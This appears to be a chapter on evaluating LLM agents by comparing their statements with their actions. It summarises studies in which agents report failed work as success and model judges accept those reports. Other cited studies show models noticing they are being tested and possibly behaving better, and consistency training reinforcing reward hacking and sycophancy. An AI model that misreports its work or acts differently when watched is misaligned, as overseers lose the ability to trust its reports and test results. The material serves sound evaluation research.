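Teachers infer understanding from a few answers, so they expect a student who defines a haiku correctly to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and may fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. Correct answers to a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. A model may have other misunderstandings, so it can answer the whole keystone correctly and still misapply the concept.

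"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. They also misjudged just over a quarter of the examples they were asked to recognise, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets random guessing at 100%.

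By this argument, an agent's ability to define a commitment does not show that it can keep one. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) similarly found that how paired agents assigned responsibility was largely unrelated to how they compromised. But measures of total behaviour can mislead too. The same agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but with little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs.

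The case for ignoring words depends on models being too inconsistent for their words to be informative. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether they are. They asked whether one number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for many different answers about the same case. In one set of cases, a patient may have chronic kidney disease. The model answers three prompts about how likely the disease is and 13 that ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers estimate the belief *z* from some of these answers and use it to predict the others:

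log-odds of choosing the test = α + β × (log-odds of *z*)

They require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the test more likely. If a model's answers are inconsistent, no value of *z* will predict them well.

The study also covered the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, with 500 cases in each of the three areas. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked roughly 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

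Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models acted at the right level of belief. A bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when

2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, so when *p* > 1/3

GPT-5.6 Terra came close to such thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt framed the decision as a bet. If a weak model puts one event at 40% and another at 20%, an evaluator can tell which event it rated as more likely, but not whether it will bet on either.

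These results are good evidence against dismissing all of a model's statements, but they cover only one-off decisions about facts. The models stated beliefs about patients and chose "test" in an answer, but they did not make promises to a partner or call tools. Evaluators therefore have to measure how informative a model's words are separately for each model and each kind of statement.

### Abilities that a set-up can hide

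Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with babies, whose poor motor control hides what they know. They drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, as if surprised.

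In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the idea to LLMs without relying on the word "know", defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Three things can hide this competence: task demands unrelated to the ability, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the model.

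Several failures described earlier fit this account. GPT-4.1 mini pairs solved mazes much better after o3 wrote their opening message, and gpt-oss-120b lost its place when its scaffold, the software around it, left out its earlier reasoning. A poor scaffold could also explain failure in a pure coordination game, where no agent has a reason to defect. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue from the lack of a motive that such a failure must show a genuine lack of coordination ability.

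Evaluators could excuse any failure by claiming that the agent has a hidden competence. Another of Firestone's examples shows how to guard against this. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his failure made it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

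Anyone who blames an agent's scaffold should name the obstacle, remove it and check whether the agent's actions improve. When researchers told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move, it still often failed to choose the best reply, so difficulty predicting the partner could not explain those failures.

The obstacle also has to be separate from the ability being tested. An evaluator can fairly simplify the format of a tool call, because the format has nothing to do with cooperation. But keeping a partner's plan in mind while writing code is part of cooperation, so an agent that needs a reminder at every step lacks some of the competence, even if it does well with the reminders.

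An agent's statements are performances too, so they can be a poor guide to its competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English. The models often did worse on this question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. A model can therefore answer wrongly despite having the competence, and it can also answer correctly by drawing on memorised text. An evaluator who credits an agent's words but excuses its acts is applying the distinction between competence and performance only to the acts.

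### Training words and acts to agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers mostly train and test a model on one answer at a time, which can't reveal a contradiction between two answers that each look fine alone. They propose scoring related answers together. In the simplest version, a pair scores 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it isn't. If each promise is paired with the act that followed, an agent that keeps 70 of 100 promises averages −0.3. Developers can add this average, with a chosen weight, to the usual training objective.

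Training could make a model's descriptions match its behaviour by changing either one. Which one changes matters a great deal for promises, because the agent at −0.3 could reach 0 by keeping all its promises or by promising only what it was going to do anyway. Claude agents in the diner's dilemma became more honest in the second way. They kept ordering the expensive dish but announced it. An agent that never promises anything would also score perfectly. Pres and colleagues recognise that such empty solutions are possible and suggest continuing to reward helpfulness during training.

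Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a more serious problem with consistency training, which can make a model's faults worse. They took open-weight models deliberately trained to have faults and applied seven methods that make a model's outputs or internal states agree across samples, wordings or formats. The two most effective methods against reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, reduced it in 80% of runs. No method reduced sycophancy in more than 42% of runs, and all of them made it worse more often than better. They suggest that such training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones.

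None of these methods compared promises with actions, so the results are only a warning by analogy. An agent that always puts its own feature first, and says so, is perfectly consistent. A high consistency score means that a partner can plan around the agent's words, but the agent may still be a bad partner.

### How far a correct statement should change a forecast

Suppose an evaluator has records of 200 episodes, half of them successes. Correct statements came before 95% of the successes and 80% of the failures. (The numbers are invented.)

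| | Successes | Failures | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statement | 95 | 80 | 175 | 54% |
| Wrong statement | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a correct statement:

chance of success = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.54

A correct statement raises the chance of success by only 4 percentage points, because agents that fail usually make one too. A wrong statement lowers it by 30 points and is therefore much more informative to the evaluator, but wrong statements appear in only one episode in eight.

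The agent's usual success rate matters as well. If it is 90%, a correct statement raises the forecast to 91% and a wrong one lowers it to 69%. A wrong statement is then a reason to check the work, but the agent will still probably succeed.

Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. Five correct statements would raise a 50% probability to 70% if each were independent evidence, but five versions of "teammates should not overwrite each other's work" are close to one piece of evidence.

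A correct answer can be better evidence that an agent will succeed if the question is harder. In the failed Jinja task, the agents discussed at length where to edit but did not settle the default value of an option. Suppose an evaluator asks each agent for that value just before it edits, and agents answer correctly before 60% of successes and 10% of failures. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, a right answer would raise the chance of success to 86% and a wrong one would lower it to 31%. Evaluators should therefore ask for specific facts that an agent on course to fail would probably get wrong, instead of general principles that nearly every agent can recite.

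### Whether model judges trust words too much

Evaluators often use another model to read transcripts, and that model must also weigh words against acts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested how models do this when predicting people. In their data, 42 students played a repeated game much like the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4o agents and could talk to the agent before each choice. Eight open-weight models then predicted the students' choices from their earlier choices, with or without the conversation.

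| Rounds in which the student stated a choice | Accuracy without the conversation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept to it | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke it | 65% | 17% |
| All | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the models' gains on kept statements offset their losses on broken ones. Their excess trust was clearest when students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game. The models gave these statements a 69% chance of being kept, but students kept only 40% of them. When the researchers gave the models a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the prediction fell to 40%.

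These models predicted people's choices, not agents', and had to answer without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may be less trusting. However, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge agents' work. The agents handled customer-service requests, and a program checked the resulting database. Five judge models read the transcripts and tried to tell real successes from failures the agent had reported as successes. No combination of judge and prompt ranked more than 65% of success-failure pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing phrases made judges more likely to accept that the work was done.

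This figure does not measure the judges' accuracy on all transcripts, because Advani selected the false successes by searching for confident closing phrases, which makes them the cases most likely to mislead. The judges also had trouble in a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message. They did barely better than chance and tended to take a long list of actions as a sign of success.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it sees and what it has to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct customer-service runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply did not detect these faults. It flagged 34–76% of the runs that contained them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often.

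When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw all the steps and was told to check them, it caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking words. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model flagged one of these promises every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A model judge can therefore check an agent's actions carefully and still miss an unsupported promise.

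### When agents recognise a test

Both words and acts can change if an agent realises that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that played assigned characters and answered a series of questions. One of them, written to be wary of exploitation, remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios and later guessed that the evaluator was checking whether its advice changed between them. Each series ran only once, in one long conversation, so the study can't show how common this is. But it suggests that awareness of being tested may depend on the assigned character as well as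 the model, so evaluators should measure it for each configuration.

Earlier research cited in the same study found that models give more socially desirable answers when they recognise a personality test. An agent that recognises a cooperation test could therefore overstate how cooperative it is, and it could also cooperate more than usual during the test. If both happen, the say–do gap may look small even though neither the agent's words nor its acts are typical.

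Evaluators can count the runs in which an agent mentions a test and report the results with and without those runs. This won't catch an agent that notices the test but doesn't mention it, so they should also compare test results with logs of ordinary work.

### What to report

Each of the following results separates two explanations that a success rate alone would leave mixed together.

| Result to report | How to obtain it | What it separates |
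|---|---|---|
| Paired scores | Mark the statement and the action in every episode, and publish all four counts | Words that go with acts from words that don't |
| Solo baseline | Give the agent its own part alone, with the partner's recorded edits | Trouble with the task from trouble with the partner |
| One side automated | Have a program make all requests, or answer them | Failing to ask from failing to help |
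| Question before the act | Ask what cooperation requires just before the agent acts | Lacking the answer from not using it |
| Several partners | Pair the agent with copies, other models and scripted partners | General skill from shared habits |
| Outcome checked by a program | Run tests or inspect files and databases | Finished work from confident reports |

The paired scores are the four cells of the two-by-two table. Evaluators should publish counts as well as percentages, because wrong statements are rare. In the invented example, success followed 5 of the 25 wrong statements, a rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 39%.

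Asking an agent a question can change what it does, so the evaluator should ask in a copy of the run and let the original continue. The copy should include the agent's reasoning so far. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before, so a copy without the agent's reasoning may not share its current belief.

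In another set of runs, the evaluator should ask the question during the run to see whether asking it makes correct actions more common.

Results with one partner may not carry over to another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that LLM agents in coordination games can work with unfamiliar partners without losing performance, but the programs that LLMs wrote for Cat and Dog could not. Tewolde and colleagues point out that when interests conflict, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population of partners. A report should therefore name the partners and give a score for each, not just an average.

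Models are still useful for scoring because a program can't interpret every statement. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, a program listed the files the agent had opened, so the model that interpreted the agent's claims didn't have to decide what the agent had done. If no program can check the outcome, evaluators should test the model judge on pairs of faulty and clean runs, as Mohammadi did, and report how often it flags each kind. A judge with many false alarms is of little use when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the flags from Mohammadi's reply-only judge would be correct.

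### Prediction, diagnosis and certification

To predict how an agent will behave in deployment, evaluators should rely mainly on what it does with the scaffold, tools and kinds of partner it will have there. They should give credit for hidden competence only if the developer plans to remove the obstacle, because otherwise users will get the agent with its faults. The agent's statements can improve the forecast, but evaluators should use its record of past statements and actions to decide how much weight to give them. Such a record corrected the models' excessive trust in students' announcements.

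An agent's words are most useful for diagnosing a fault. Suppose agent A edits the top half of the shared file and overwrites B's work. If A said beforehand that B would take the bottom half, it probably misjudged its partner, and better information about B should help. If A correctly predicted that B would take the top half, more such information probably won't help, and the developer should check whether A had lost track of the file, was pursuing another objective, or could not work out the best response. Either way, the statement only suggests a cause, and the developer still has to change one thing and rerun the episode to test it.

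Evaluators certifying safety should give almost no weight to a correct statement, because agents that fail can usually produce one, and an agent that recognises the test has even more reason to. Bad statements should still count, so if an agent privately plans to break a promise, a certifier should investigate even if the episode ends well.

Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, yet it would fail about 100 times over 10,000 tasks. When such failures would be serious, a certifier should also require controls that don't depend on the agent keeping its word, such as a harness that enforces the agreed split of the file, and test those controls separately.
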